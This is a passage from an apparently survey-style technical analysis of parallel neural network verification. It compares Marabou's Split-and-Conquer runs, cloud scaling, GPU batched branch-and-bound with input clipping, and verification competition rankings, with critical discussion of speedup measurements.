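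The paper does not explain these results. Timeouts are one possible cause. If each timeout splits a subquery into four, a subquery has to go through four rounds of timeouts before its pieces are as small as those from an initial split into 4,096. Some of the later splits may also have made the subqueries harder to solve, an effect that Wu and colleagues observed in 2020.

Tuning helped more here. The program found better settings for 53 of the queries and cut the total time on them by 44%. The new settings always made the base solver split less on inputs and more on neurons, and in 45 of the 53 cases it stopped splitting on inputs altogether. This goes against the usual advice for networks with few inputs, such as these, which have at most 20. On id540.ep57775, the tuned run took 148 seconds, about a fifth of the static mode's time.

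The dynamic mode may have answered two queries incorrectly. It reported SAT on id76.ep98692 and id540.ep57595, while the static, tuned and sequential runs all reported UNSAT. The paper does not mention this disagreement. Running the network on the reported counterexamples would show whether they are real. If both SAT answers are false, the dynamic mode solved 256 queries correctly rather than 258.

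### A straggler in Boolean solving

*Cubing for Tuning* also tested the method on Boolean formulas, using up to 32,768 cubes and 23 workers. Tuning reduced the number of conflicts on all 24 formulas taken from earlier cube-and-conquer research, and it reduced the solving time on 23 of them. Wu and colleagues then tried the 73 formulas that had gone unsolved in the SAT competitions from 2022 to 2024. They solved seven within an hour, one of them only with tuning.

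On one of the seven, grs_192_256, tuning lowered the number of conflicts by 29%, but the time after the initial division rose from 1,390 to 1,963 seconds. Most cubes were solved faster, but one straggler took more than 1,000 seconds with the new settings, compared with less than 300 with the default ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that a worker reached this cube late in the run, so the other workers had little left to do while it finished.

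The upper bound on $T$ allows a 1,000-second cube that starts last to add almost 1,000 seconds to the run. If that cube starts first, the other workers can solve the remaining cubes in the meantime. Wu and colleagues suggest learning which cubes are hard and starting those early. A time budget would also help, since the solver could divide the cube after a few minutes.

Wu and colleagues found no other formula on which a single cube dominated the running time. Stragglers may be fairly rare when a formula is split into tens of thousands of cubes, at least for formulas that suit cube-and-conquer.

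### What the comparison cannot separate

Marabou's static configuration started with 4,096 subqueries and never divided them again, while the dynamic one started with 16 and divided those that timed out. The static configuration's better times on some hard robot-navigation queries may come from the finer initial division rather than from the absence of timeouts. A dynamic run that started with 4,096 subqueries might have done just as well, and a static run with only 16 would probably have had more stragglers.

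The fixed and adaptive methods also differ in the order in which they try subqueries. Order matters greatly on the activation-pattern queries, where one counterexample ends the run. Trying the 4,096 subqueries in random order, or giving each a short first attempt, might have closed much of the gap without further division. The tuned configuration found most of its counterexamples with short attempts on the same initial partition, which supports this.

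The software differs too. Marabou's dynamic mode is built into the solver, while the static configuration is a Python prototype that starts Marabou as a separate program for each subquery, which adds start-up time on easy queries. The paper lists only one result per query for each configuration, so it is unclear how much the times would vary between runs.

A cleaner test would run Split-and-Conquer twice on each query with the same initial subqueries, once with a finite first time budget and once with an infinite one. Any difference beyond random variation would come from the time budgets and the divisions they trigger. Repeating the test with 16, 256 and 4,096 initial subqueries would show whether dynamic division still helps when the initial partition is already fine-grained.

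## Measured speedups on ACAS Xu and image networks

Wu and colleagues measured the speedup over a single core in 2020 by running sequential Marabou and Split-and-Conquer on the same 680 queries. Comparing two parallel modes does not show this speedup. The modes did not solve the same queries, so the results should be compared with care.

### Speedup, efficiency and queries solved

The speedup of a parallel run is the sequential time divided by the parallel time on the same queries. Parallel efficiency is the speedup divided by the number of cores. If a query takes 800 seconds on one core and 200 on eight, the speedup is 4 and the efficiency is 50%. The parallel run takes up 1,600 core-seconds, twice as many as the sequential run.

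The number of queries solved within a time limit reflects a speedup only on queries that the speedup brings under the limit. With a one-hour limit, a speedup of 4 adds exactly the queries that take one core between one and four hours. Queries that take ten minutes or ten hours do not change the count, even though the solver is four times as fast on them too.

Published tables often give the total time for the queries that each mode solved. Dividing one total by another makes sense only if both cover the same queries. On the satisfiable MNIST queries, for example, sequential Marabou solved 11 in 2,349 seconds, and the parallel configuration that solved the most solved 29 in 19,351 seconds. The parallel total is about eight times larger because it includes at least 18 queries that the sequential solver did not finish, so the ratio does not measure how eight cores compare with one.

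Another option is to count every timeout as a full hour, as Swisa and Katz did for their learned splitting rule. Over all 680 queries, this gives about 947,000 seconds for sequential Marabou and 590,000 for phase splitting on eight cores, a ratio of 1.6. This ratio is also hard to interpret, because any query that neither mode solved adds an hour to both totals and pulls the ratio towards 1.

### The 2020 experiment

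Wu and colleagues used 180 ACAS Xu queries, 200 TinyTaxiNet queries and 300 MNIST queries. Each parallel run had 8 cores and 64 GB of memory, and each sequential run had one core and 8 GB. Every run had a one-hour wall-clock limit, so a parallel run could use up to eight core-hours, compared with one for a sequential run.

| Networks | Answer | Sequential, 1 core | Input splitting, 8 cores | Phase splitting, 8 cores |
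|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | UNSAT | 101 | 130 | 125 |
| | SAT | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| TinyTaxiNet (200) | UNSAT | 141 | 110 | 147 |
| | SAT | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| MNIST (300) | UNSAT | 140 | 78 | 181 |
| | SAT | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| All (680) | Both | 467 | 416 | 554 |

On ACAS Xu, most of the extra UNSAT answers come from property 1. Sequential Marabou proved it for 17 of the 45 networks, while input splitting proved it for 42 and phase splitting for 37. The other four come from property 2. Properties 3 and 4 could not add any, because sequential Marabou had already solved all 90 of those queries.

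On MNIST, phase splitting helped most on the largest network. It raised the number of UNSAT answers from 73 to 80 on the network with 100 ReLUs, from 37 to 46 on the one with 200, and from 30 to 55 on the one with 400.

Using input splitting for ACAS Xu and phase splitting for images gives 559 solved queries. Wu and colleagues calculated this number from the two sets of runs they already had. They then ran the same combination with their additional techniques:

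| Configuration | SAT | UNSAT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination alone | 101 | 458 | 559 |
| With the direction heuristic | 105 | 461 | 566 |
| With iterative propagation | 99 | 463 | 562 |
| With both | 109 | 465 | 574 |

These differences are small compared with the gain from dividing the queries at all. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs in this experiment, so chance may have determined whether a few queries were solved. On the MNIST network with 200 ReLUs, for instance, the four configurations found 6, 7, 4 and 9 counterexamples. The researchers also tuned the settings on a small subset of the same benchmarks, which could favour Marabou slightly.

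### Why eight cores did worse than one on images

Eight cores with input splitting proved 188 image queries UNSAT, while one core without splitting proved 281. This is probably because halving one pixel's range barely changes the query. Each of the eight initial boxes is then almost as hard as the original, but gets less than the full hour available to the sequential solver.

The time budgets make this worse. Suppose that division makes no subquery easier, and take the MNIST network with 100 ReLUs, where the first budget is probably 10 seconds. Every round has four times as many subqueries as the last, with budgets 1.5 times as long, so it takes six times as long:

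| Round | Subqueries | Budget for each | Time on eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 s | 10 s |
| 2 | 32 | 15 s | 60 s |
| 3 | 128 | 22.5 s | 360 s |
| 4 | 512 | 33.75 s | 2,160 s |
| 5 | 2,048 | about 51 s | about 3.6 hours |

The first four rounds take 43 minutes, and the hour runs out early in the fifth. No subquery gets more than 51 seconds of solver time. A query that one core could finish in three minutes would remain unsolved after eight workers had used eight core-hours. Three minutes is a realistic solving time, since sequential Marabou averaged 163 seconds on the UNSAT queries it solved on this network.

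Real divisions are slightly more useful than this, and input splitting still solved 47 of these queries, compared with 73 for the sequential solver. A simple safeguard would be to keep one of the eight workers on the undivided query for the whole hour. That worker would use an eighth of the hardware and should solve nearly every query that sequential Marabou solves.

Input splitting found 19 MNIST counterexamples, compared with 11 on one core. One subquery that finds a counterexample is enough for a SAT answer, so the others can remain unsolved. Phase splitting avoids the main problem with input splitting, which is consistent with the ten-input limit that Wu and colleagues later set for input splitting in Marabou 2.0.

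### Speedups on properties 3 and 4

Every mode solved all 45 queries for each of properties 3 and 4, so their total times can be compared. The table gives the total times for the 42 UNSAT queries of each property, along with the speedups and efficiencies calculated from them.

| Mode | Property 3 | Speedup | Efficiency | Property 4 | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 18,254 s | – | – | 6,689 s | – | – |
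| Input splitting | 4,900 s | 3.7 | 47% | 1,468 s | 4.6 | 57% |
| Phase splitting | 4,569 s | 4.0 | 50% | 2,205 s | 3.0 | 38% |
| Input splitting with both extra techniques | 6,295 s | 2.9 | 36% | 3,159 s | 2.1 | 26% |

Eight cores therefore made Marabou about four times as fast on these queries. Neither way of splitting was better on both properties. The configuration in the last row solved the most queries overall but has the lowest speedups here. Iterative propagation takes time on every query, and these queries were easy enough to solve without it.

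An efficiency of about 50% means the parallel runs occupied roughly twice as much core time as the sequential ones. On property 3, an average query took 435 seconds on one core and 117 seconds on eight, or 933 core-seconds. Timed-out calls, idle workers and work repeated in several subqueries could all contribute to the extra time, but Wu and colleagues do not measure them separately.

When all 42 answers for property 3 are needed, running the queries as a batch would be faster than splitting each one. Eight sequential solvers running in parallel on different queries would ideally finish in about 2,280 seconds, compared with 4,900 seconds for input splitting applied to one query at a time. Splitting a query helps when one answer is urgent or when the query would otherwise exceed the time limit.

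For property 1, the totals give only a lower bound. Sequential Marabou solved 17 queries in 32,455 seconds, and input splitting solved 42 in 37,125. If those 17 are among the 42, the sequential solver would have needed at least another 25 hours for the remaining 25. The speedup on the 42 queries is then at least

$$\frac{32{,}455+25\times3{,}600}{37{,}125}\approx3.3.$$

It could be much higher, since some of the 25 might have taken one core many hours.

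#### Did the solver settings also differ?

Some of the speedup may come from better solver settings rather than from the eight cores and the division. On networks with at most ten inputs, the Split-and-Conquer runs used symbolic bound tightening, and the base solver split on a ReLU after one repair instead of 20. Wu and colleagues list these settings for the Split-and-Conquer configurations but do not say whether the sequential runs on ACAS Xu also used them.

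This uncertainty does not affect the comparison between input and phase splitting, because both modes used Split-and-Conquer. It does not apply to the image networks, which all have more than ten inputs. Running Split-and-Conquer on ACAS Xu with a single worker would have shown how much of the speedup came from the settings and the division, and how much from the other seven cores.

### How SAT queries can gain more than the number of cores

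On the TinyTaxiNet network with 128 inputs, sequential Marabou found 23 counterexamples in 3,423 seconds. Input splitting found the same number in 236 seconds, and phase splitting did so in 63 seconds. If these were the same 23 queries, input splitting was about 14 times faster and phase splitting about 54 times faster, on only eight cores.

The speedup on a satisfiable (SAT) query can exceed the number of workers because the run can end as soon as one worker finds a counterexample. Suppose a query has eight parts. The first seven contain no solution and take 100 seconds each, and the last has a counterexample that takes 2 seconds to find. A solver that works through the parts in order needs 702 seconds. Eight workers running in parallel need 2 seconds, a speedup of 351.

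Most of that gain comes from the order of the search. One core could imitate eight workers by working briefly on each part in turn, and would take about eight times as long. In the example, that is 16 seconds instead of 702. For the measured totals, one core imitating the phase-splitting run would need about $8\times63=504$ seconds, while the sequential solver took 3,423 seconds, nearly seven times as long. The activation-pattern queries that Wu and colleagues tested in 2025 also gained mainly from finding counterexamples early.

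The speedup of 54 may come mostly from a single query. The sequential total of 3,423 seconds is less than the one-hour limit, so one query that took almost an hour could account for nearly all of it. The published tables give only totals, and the average satisfiable query may have had a much smaller speedup.

Parallel runs can also be slower than sequential ones on satisfiable queries. On the TinyTaxiNet network with 2,048 inputs, each mode found 11 counterexamples. Sequential Marabou took 1,168 seconds, input splitting 1,579 and phase splitting 370. On the three satisfiable queries for ACAS Xu property 4, the total rose from 5 seconds for the sequential run to 11 or 12 for the parallel runs, probably because starting several solvers took longer than the search.

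Speedups are similarly uneven in Boolean satisfiability solving. *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (Schreiber and Sanders) reports that earlier large-scale solvers achieved speedups greater than the number of processors on particular formulas, but could not use many processors efficiently on most. An average speedup across both SAT and UNSAT queries can therefore depend heavily on a few lucky runs.

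The speedup on UNSAT queries can also exceed the number of cores, but only if splitting the query reduces the total work. Cube-and-conquer reduced the total work on the van der Waerden problems, where it was faster even on one core. The speedups of 3 to 4.6 on properties 3 and 4 show no sign of such an effect.

### The comparison with Neurify

Wu and colleagues also ran Neurify, the parallel verifier by Wang and colleagues, on the same queries with eight cores. Neurify solved 533, while Marabou with both extra techniques solved 574. This table lists the MNIST networks by their number of ReLUs.

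| Networks | UNSAT, Marabou | UNSAT, Neurify | SAT, Marabou | SAT, Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 131 | 133 | 45 | 39 |
| TinyTaxiNet, 2,048 inputs | 89 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| TinyTaxiNet, 128 inputs | 60 | 65 | 24 | 24 |
| MNIST, 100 ReLUs | 80 | 54 | 13 | 8 |
| MNIST, 200 ReLUs | 47 | 45 | 9 | 13 |
| MNIST, 400 ReLUs | 58 | 54 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 465 | 432 | 109 | 101 |

Neurify was much faster than Marabou on most of the queries it solved. It took 742 seconds for the 42 UNSAT queries of property 3, compared with 4,900 for Marabou's input splitting, and 49 seconds for property 4, compared with 1,468. It also proved property 1 for all 45 networks in 558 seconds, while no Marabou configuration proved it for more than 43. Both tools had eight cores, so extra hardware cannot explain these differences. On ACAS Xu, Neurify's tighter bounds probably gave it a larger speedup than Marabou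 would have gained from several extra processors.

Neurify found fewer counterexamples on ACAS Xu because it looks for them by sampling random points, which depends on luck.

Wu and colleagues suggest that Neurify's results reflect its eager splitting. Neurify divides the input region and calls solvers early, which solves some queries within seconds. On harder queries, the number of regions and solver calls grows exponentially, and Neurify solved very few queries after the first 1,500 seconds. Marabou splits lazily, trying each subquery for a while before dividing it. This sometimes wastes time but creates fewer subqueries, and Marabou kept solving queries later in the hour.

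The explanation is plausible, but the detailed results only partly support it. On ACAS Xu, Neurify divides the input region, and it proved more queries UNSAT than any Marabou configuration. It fell behind on MNIST, where it handles troublesome neurons with a linear solver instead of dividing the input region. The number of solver calls can still grow exponentially with this method, but the experiment did not measure it.

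Wu and colleagues also say that symbolic bounds become slower to compute and less effective on deeper networks with more inputs, but depth alone does not explain where Neurify lost to Marabou. The smallest MNIST network accounts for 31 queries of Marabou's 41-query lead. On the largest, which has twice as many layers, the tools differ by only five queries. Neurify did better than Marabou on the deeper TinyTaxiNet network.

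The two tools differ in their bounds, their base solvers and the way they search for counterexamples, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lazy splitting. It does show that the tools are good at different queries, since taking the faster result for each query, from Neurify or any Marabou configuration, would solve significantly more queries than the best Marabou configuration alone.

### A thousand workers in the cloud

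Eight cores are too few to show how far Split-and-Conquer can scale. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with up to 1,000 workers on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that rents out processors for short tasks. They used the cloud version of the algorithm, which can also run on a local machine because it is built on a platform called gg that supports both.

The researchers chose five of the hardest UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu that Marabou could solve in under two hours on four cores. All runs used input splitting, and the cloud runs used between 4 and 1,000 workers. For comparison, the researchers ran both the ordinary multi-threaded program and the gg version on a local machine with 4 to 16 workers. They ran each query three times in the cloud and used the median, because network delays vary.

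With equal numbers of workers, all three versions took about the same time, so the platform added little overhead. The mean time fell steadily as the number of workers grew to just over a hundred. Beyond that, adding workers helped less, but the average query already took only a few minutes.

Wu and colleagues base their claim of steady scaling on a graph with logarithmic scales whose curve has a constant slope. A constant slope means that doubling the number of workers always divides the time by the same factor, but that factor need not be 2. If it were 1.75, going from 4 to 128 workers would make the run about 16 times as fast rather than 32. The smallest run used four workers, so the experiment does not measure the speedup over sequential Marabou.

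The curve has to flatten at some point because a subquery can time out repeatedly, and these calls must happen one after another. With a first budget of 5 seconds and a factor of 1.5, eight timeouts in a row take

$$5\times\frac{1.5^8-1}{0.5}\approx246\text{ seconds}.$$

A run with such a chain takes more than four minutes even with unlimited workers.

Wu and colleagues raised the number of parts they split a query into after each timeout from 4 to 16 as they added workers, so the curve shows the combined effect of both changes.

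The experiment is encouraging but narrow. It covers five UNSAT queries from one family of networks, and each query is hard enough to keep many workers busy. It does not test phase splitting, which the larger image networks need, and Wu and colleagues leave the question of how that method performs with many workers to future work.

In the closest follow-up, *SAT Solving in the Serverless Cloud*, Ozdemir, Wu and Barrett (2021) built a solver for Boolean formulas on the same platform, with the same kind of growing time budgets. They tested it on eight formulas that no solver had solved in the cloud track of the 2020 SAT competition. It solved none of them with 64 threads and four hours, but with 1,000 Lambda workers and one hour it solved three, all UNSAT, in 24 to 48 minutes each.

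The cloud run could use up to 1,000 core-hours per formula, about four times as many as the local run, so part of its success comes from more computing time. One of the three formulas allows a rough comparison with a different solver, Treengeling, which took 9,331 seconds on 64 threads. The cloud solver took 2,559 seconds, so it was 3.6 times as fast with almost 16 times as many workers.

Ozdemir and colleagues compared their solver with others on 16 formulas, using one machine with 64 threads and a one-hour limit. Their solver solved 13, while the original cube-and-conquer program, which makes a fixed partition, solved six. But the fixed partition was faster on all five formulas that both solved, by factors of 1.4 to 4.

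They also identify a weakness that Split-and-Conquer shares. Their solver decides when to divide without checking how many workers are idle. Most workers may therefore be idle while a few work on hard subproblems, or the solver may keep dividing when all of them are already busy. They propose dividing more when workers are idle and less when they are not. Schreiber and Sanders instead change the number of processors. Their system, Mallob, can add processors to a job or remove them while it is running.

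### Later measurements on neural networks

The 2020 speedups were measured with an older base solver, which DeepSoI has since replaced as Marabou's default. A faster base solver could make splitting queries less useful, since more of them would finish before the first timeout, or it could solve the subqueries faster too.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that Marabou entered ten sets of benchmarks with Split-and-Conquer as its parallel method. But a competition score reflects the whole tool, so it cannot show how much of the performance came from running in parallel.

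*PICID* measures the speedup more directly by comparing a clause-learning version of Marabou with and without Split-and-Conquer, using 16 cores for the parallel runs. The times below are averages over the queries that every tested method solved, and the speedups and efficiencies are calculated from these averages.

| Benchmark | Answer | Sequential | 16 cores | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
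| ACAS Xu | UNSAT | 226 s | 128 s | 1.8 | 11% |
| ACAS Xu | SAT | 241 s | 59 s | 4.1 | 25% |
| MNIST | UNSAT | 75 s | 50 s | 1.5 | 9% |
| MNIST | SAT | 845 s | 150 s | 5.6 | 35% |
| SafeNLP | UNSAT | 18.7 s | 9.2 s | 2.0 | 13% |

On UNSAT queries, these speedups are much lower than the 3 to 4.6 measured on properties 3 and 4 in 2020, despite twice as many cores. This may be partly because this solver learns from conflicts but does not share them between parallel subqueries. The 2020 solver did not learn from conflicts, so splitting a query did not cause this loss.

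The averages also leave out every query that at least one method failed to solve. These are the hard queries, where parallel solving should help most. On ACAS Xu, using 16 cores raised the number of queries solved within 90 minutes from 137 to 155. On MNIST, the number rose from 234 to 269, and 29 of the 35 additional answers were SAT.

The paper's summary gives larger improvements, of 4 to 10.2 times for UNSAT queries. Those figures compare the parallel clause-learning solver with an older sequential Marabou that also writes proofs, so they include the gains from both clause learning and using 16 cores.

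This version of Marabou, unlike earlier ones, can produce a proof of an UNSAT answer from a parallel run. Each worker writes the proof for its own subqueries, and one worker joins the proofs at the end. The joined proofs take longer to check than proofs from sequential runs, probably because the workers prove similar facts separately. On the ACAS Xu queries that all methods solved, solving on 16 cores was an average of 98 seconds faster, but checking the proof took 174 seconds longer. Solving and checking together therefore took longer for the parallel run than for the sequential one.

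## Batches of subproblems inside a single GPU solver

Split-and-Conquer starts a separate solver for each subquery. The leading recent verifiers instead keep all the subqueries in one program. They use a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that applies the same operation to many numbers at once, to compute bounds for thousands of subqueries together. They still split on input ranges or ReLU phases.

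### How the batched loop works

A batched solver keeps a pool of open subproblems, which are the ones it has not yet settled. It repeats four steps until the pool is empty, and then answers UNSAT:

1. Take up to $n$ subproblems from the pool.
2. Compute bounds for all of them in one pass on the GPU.
3. Close those whose bounds prove the property.
4. Split each of the others in two and put both parts back in the pool.

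Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) that the library behind the verifier α,β-CROWN can handle up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass. Batching works because computing DeepPoly/CROWN bounds consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and the steps are the same for every subproblem. Simplex is harder to batch because the number of steps varies between subproblems.

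Phase splits fit the same scheme. The β-CROWN method builds the fixed phases into the bound computation, so the solver does not need a linear program for each subproblem. In the running example, where $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, if both neurons are active, linear bounds keep $y$ as $2x_1$ and give $y\le2$ without a linear program.

The loop needs no time budgets, and an unbalanced split does not leave hardware idle. A hard part of the input region produces more subproblems, which take up more of the next batches. The GPU is underused mainly at the start. The pool begins with one subproblem and can at most double each round, so filling a batch of 4,096 takes at least 12 rounds.

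### Cutting away what is already proved

The basic loop uses bounds only to decide whether a whole box is finished. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, also use them to remove the part of a box that the bounds already prove. Suppose the property is $f(x)\ge0$, and bound propagation gives $f(x)\ge a\cdot x+c$ on a box. The property then holds wherever $a\cdot x+c\ge0$, and only inputs with $a\cdot x+c\le0$ need more work. The input-splitting loop becomes:

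1. Take up to $n$ boxes from the pool, each with the linear bound computed for its parent.
2. Compute new bounds for all the boxes, using the parent's bound as an extra constraint to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. This is complete clipping.
3. Split each box in two and give both halves the new linear bound.
4. Shrink each half to the smallest box that contains its unproved part. This is relaxed clipping.
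5. Discard the boxes that are proved or empty, and return the others to the pool with their linear bounds.

Suppose the query in the running example is whether $y$ can reach 2.5. On the whole region, the linear bound $y\le x_1+2$ allows $y$ to reach 3, but it proves that $y$ stays below 2.5 wherever $x_1<0.5$. If the solver splits the region at $x_1=0$, it can drop the left half, which is already proved, and clip the right half to $0.5\le x_1\le1$. The new linear bound there is $y\le1.6x_1+0.8\le2.4$, which closes the query. The solver computes bounds for two boxes, whereas repeatedly halving $x_1$ without clipping would require bounds for five.

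Relaxed clipping takes very little arithmetic. If input $j$ has the range $[l_j,u_j]$ and $a_i$ is positive, the constraint $a\cdot x+c\le0$ gives input $i$ the upper bound

$$x_i\le\frac{-c-\sum_{j\ne i}\min(a_jl_j,\,a_ju_j)}{a_i}.$$

If $a_i$ is negative, the same expression is a lower bound. The solver then updates the neurons' ranges by evaluating their stored linear bounds on the smaller box. Zhou and colleagues give an example with three hidden layers in which this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while recomputing the bounds from scratch can take 10 seconds.

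Complete clipping minimises or maximises a neuron's linear bound over only the points in the input box that satisfy the constraints. With one constraint, this is equivalent to the fractional knapsack problem, so sorting the input coordinates by a ratio similar to value per unit of weight gives the exact answer. With several constraints, the solver handles them one at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the best one. Each round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU, while the optimiser Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations.

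### Results on networks with few inputs

The table gives the total time on the queries proved and the number of subproblems for three competition benchmarks. The second is about the stability of neural controllers, and the third covers networks used in computer systems.

| Method | ACAS Xu | Controller stability | Computer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 281 s, 7.2 million | 115 s, 142 million | 1,581 s, 4.4 million |
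| Relaxed clipping | 150 s, 2.6 million | 98 s, 66 million | 1,166 s, 2.3 million |
| Relaxed and complete clipping | 169 s, 1.5 million | 84 s, 5.3 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million |

Clipping raised the number of ACAS Xu queries proved from 138 to 139 and left the other two counts unchanged. Its main effect was to reduce the number of subproblems, by 79% on ACAS Xu and 96% on controller stability when the solver used both kinds of clipping. This reduction did not always save time. On the computer-systems networks, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping, because each subproblem needed more computation.

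The times without clipping may not be fully comparable with the others. Zhou and colleagues mark that row with the symbol they use elsewhere for results from the 2024 competition, so the hardware may have differed. The subproblem counts depend much less on hardware.

Clipping made the largest difference on a stability query for a quadrotor. Without it, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. With relaxed clipping, it took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and adding complete clipping reduced this to 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a similar query over a larger region, only the version with complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

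The method also works with phase splits, because fixing a neuron's phase gives a linear constraint on the inputs. Combined with β-CROWN on the same hardware, it raised the number of queries proved from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet.

### Compared with separate solver instances

Starting a subproblem takes far less time inside a batched solver than in a separate solver call. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN without clipping averaged about 40 microseconds per subproblem. In the experiment with 4,096 fixed subqueries, Marabou's workers needed about 0.03 seconds for each one, even on a query that was easy to solve undivided. That is roughly 750 times as long, but a Marabou call can run a complete search, whereas the batched solver computes only one set of bounds per subproblem. At 0.03 seconds each, starting the quadrotor query's 1.1 billion subproblems would take more than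 a year of processor time.

**Reusing bounds and cuts** is easier when one program handles all the subproblems. Both halves of a box inherit their parent's linear bound without communication between processes. α,β-CROWN can also use subproblems it has already closed to derive cuts, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of phases. On the oval22 image benchmark, these cuts raised the number of queries proved from 20 to 25, and clipping raised it to 27.

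On large networks, batched solvers often compute the hidden neurons' ranges once at the start and keep them, because updating them for every subproblem would be too slow. A separate solver computes these ranges for its own smaller region, so they may be tighter. Clipping gives a batched solver part of this advantage.

A GPU is less important for small networks. Zhou and colleagues cite figures from the 2021 competition in which the verifier nnenum proved 139 ACAS Xu queries in 213 seconds using only CPUs. α,β-CROWN took 281 seconds, but the comparison is rough because the two results come from different years and machines.

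Split-and-Conquer accepts any complete verifier as its **base solver**, whereas a batched loop needs a bounding method that can treat many subproblems identically. This excludes some useful solvers. The verifier PyRAT, for example, guarantees correct handling of floating-point rounding only on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of UNSAT answers as a long-term goal for the competition, which would favour solvers that can write them.

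### When an outer division can still help

A query can also be divided twice, first among several machines and then into batches on each machine's GPU. The quadrotor query took 22 hours, so eight equally hard parts on eight similar machines would ideally take less than three hours. The first division has to produce few parts, because α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds to start in the 2026 competition. Starting it separately for each of 4,096 subqueries would take more than six hours on one machine. Keeping the program loaded between subqueries would avoid most of that start-up time.

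After a few rounds, the solver could divide the work among machines by sending each one a share of the open subproblems in its pool, along with their stored bounds. These subproblems together cover every input that the solver has not yet proved safe, so it would not need to split the original region again. Machines would still need to exchange subproblems later if some shares proved much harder than others.

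Splitting a query before it reaches the solver remains useful for CPU-only solvers such as Marabou, whose search does not run in GPU batches. It helps less with memory limits. Each subquery contains the whole network, so splitting the query cannot make an oversized network fit on a GPU. If the open subproblems take up too much GPU memory, a single solver can use smaller batches or keep some of them in main memory.

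Researchers have measured outer division with CPU solvers, as in Marabou's cloud experiment with up to 1,000 workers. Zhou and colleagues, like Vorobyov and Ilyushin, study computation inside one verifier, so their results do not show how much outer division would help a GPU solver.

### Dividing the network instead of the query

Vorobyov and Ilyushin use two GPUs to verify networks that are too large for one GPU's memory, rather than to save time. They divide the network's weights, not the query, so both GPUs work on the same batch and have to exchange data throughout the bound computation.

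They adapt two methods from the training of large models. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of the weight matrices and computes part of each layer. This cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB on a network with one very wide hidden layer, but in deeper networks the method falls back on interval bounds for some neurons. The resulting bounds are still correct but much looser, differing from the single-GPU bounds by up to 5.6 on networks labelled 256×4 and by almost 800 on one labelled 256×6. Looser bounds would force a complete solver to split more often.

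In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix. The GPUs assemble a layer's full matrix just before using it and discard it afterwards. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. The method also proved a CIFAR-100 query with branch and bound, but most of the memory there went to settings that the solver optimises for each neuron, so dividing the weights helps less.

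In early runs, fully sharded data parallelism seemed to have a 27-fold advantage over a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the two modes had processed different workloads, because only the single-GPU mode adjusted its batch size automatically and discarded some subproblems early. They added a setting that fixes the same number of subproblems per round for both modes, so that their peak memory can be compared. Any comparison of outer division with batching would also need to check that the workloads match.

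### What the competition rankings show

Marabou did not take part in the 2026 competition, the latest with results, and was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025. Its most recent placing is from 2024, when *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) listed it third of eight tools, with Split-and-Conquer as its parallel method. Teams choose between machines of equal cost, and the table shows whether each tool's machine had a GPU.

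| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st, GPU | 1st, GPU | 1st, GPU |
| PyRAT | 2nd, CPU | 3rd, CPU | 3rd, GPU |
| Marabou | 3rd, CPU | – | – |
| nnenum | 4th, CPU | 6th, CPU | 11th, CPU |
| NNV | 5th, CPU | 5th, GPU | 5th, GPU |
| NeVer2 | 6th, GPU | – | – |
| CORA | 7th, GPU | 4th, GPU | 6th, GPU |
| NeuralSAT | 8th, GPU | 2nd, GPU | 4th, GPU |

The 2025 places come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 a new GPU tool, Vibecheck, came second, and the top eight tools all ran on GPU machines. Ladner and colleagues conclude that GPU tools combining linear bounds with branch and bound perform best. But in 2024, CPU tools took second to fifth place and three GPU tools came last.

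These rankings do not isolate the effect of how a tool divides queries, because Marabou and α,β-CROWN also differ in base solver, bounds and hardware. In the 2024 results that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, Marabou proved none of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet queries. Those networks have millions of weights, and Marabou's base solver may have been too slow on them for any division to help. Marabou also used a different method on a vision-transformer benchmark, where it computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, which could wrongly report UNSAT.

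The scoring gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points, so a tool loses many points by not supporting a benchmark. One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, and NeuralSAT had 94 results in 2026 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Speed earns no bonus, so a parallel speedup raises the score only if it brings a query under its time limit.

Many competition queries also need no division. The 2026 entry SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and gives up if both fail. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track queries without splitting or using a GPU, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. Most of the gap was in UNSAT answers (544 against 1,982) rather than SAT answers (1,007 against 1,182). Both tools use the same library for linear bounds, so splitting probably explains much of the UNSAT gap, but α,β-CROWN also had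 a GPU, cuts and an exact solver for smaller networks.
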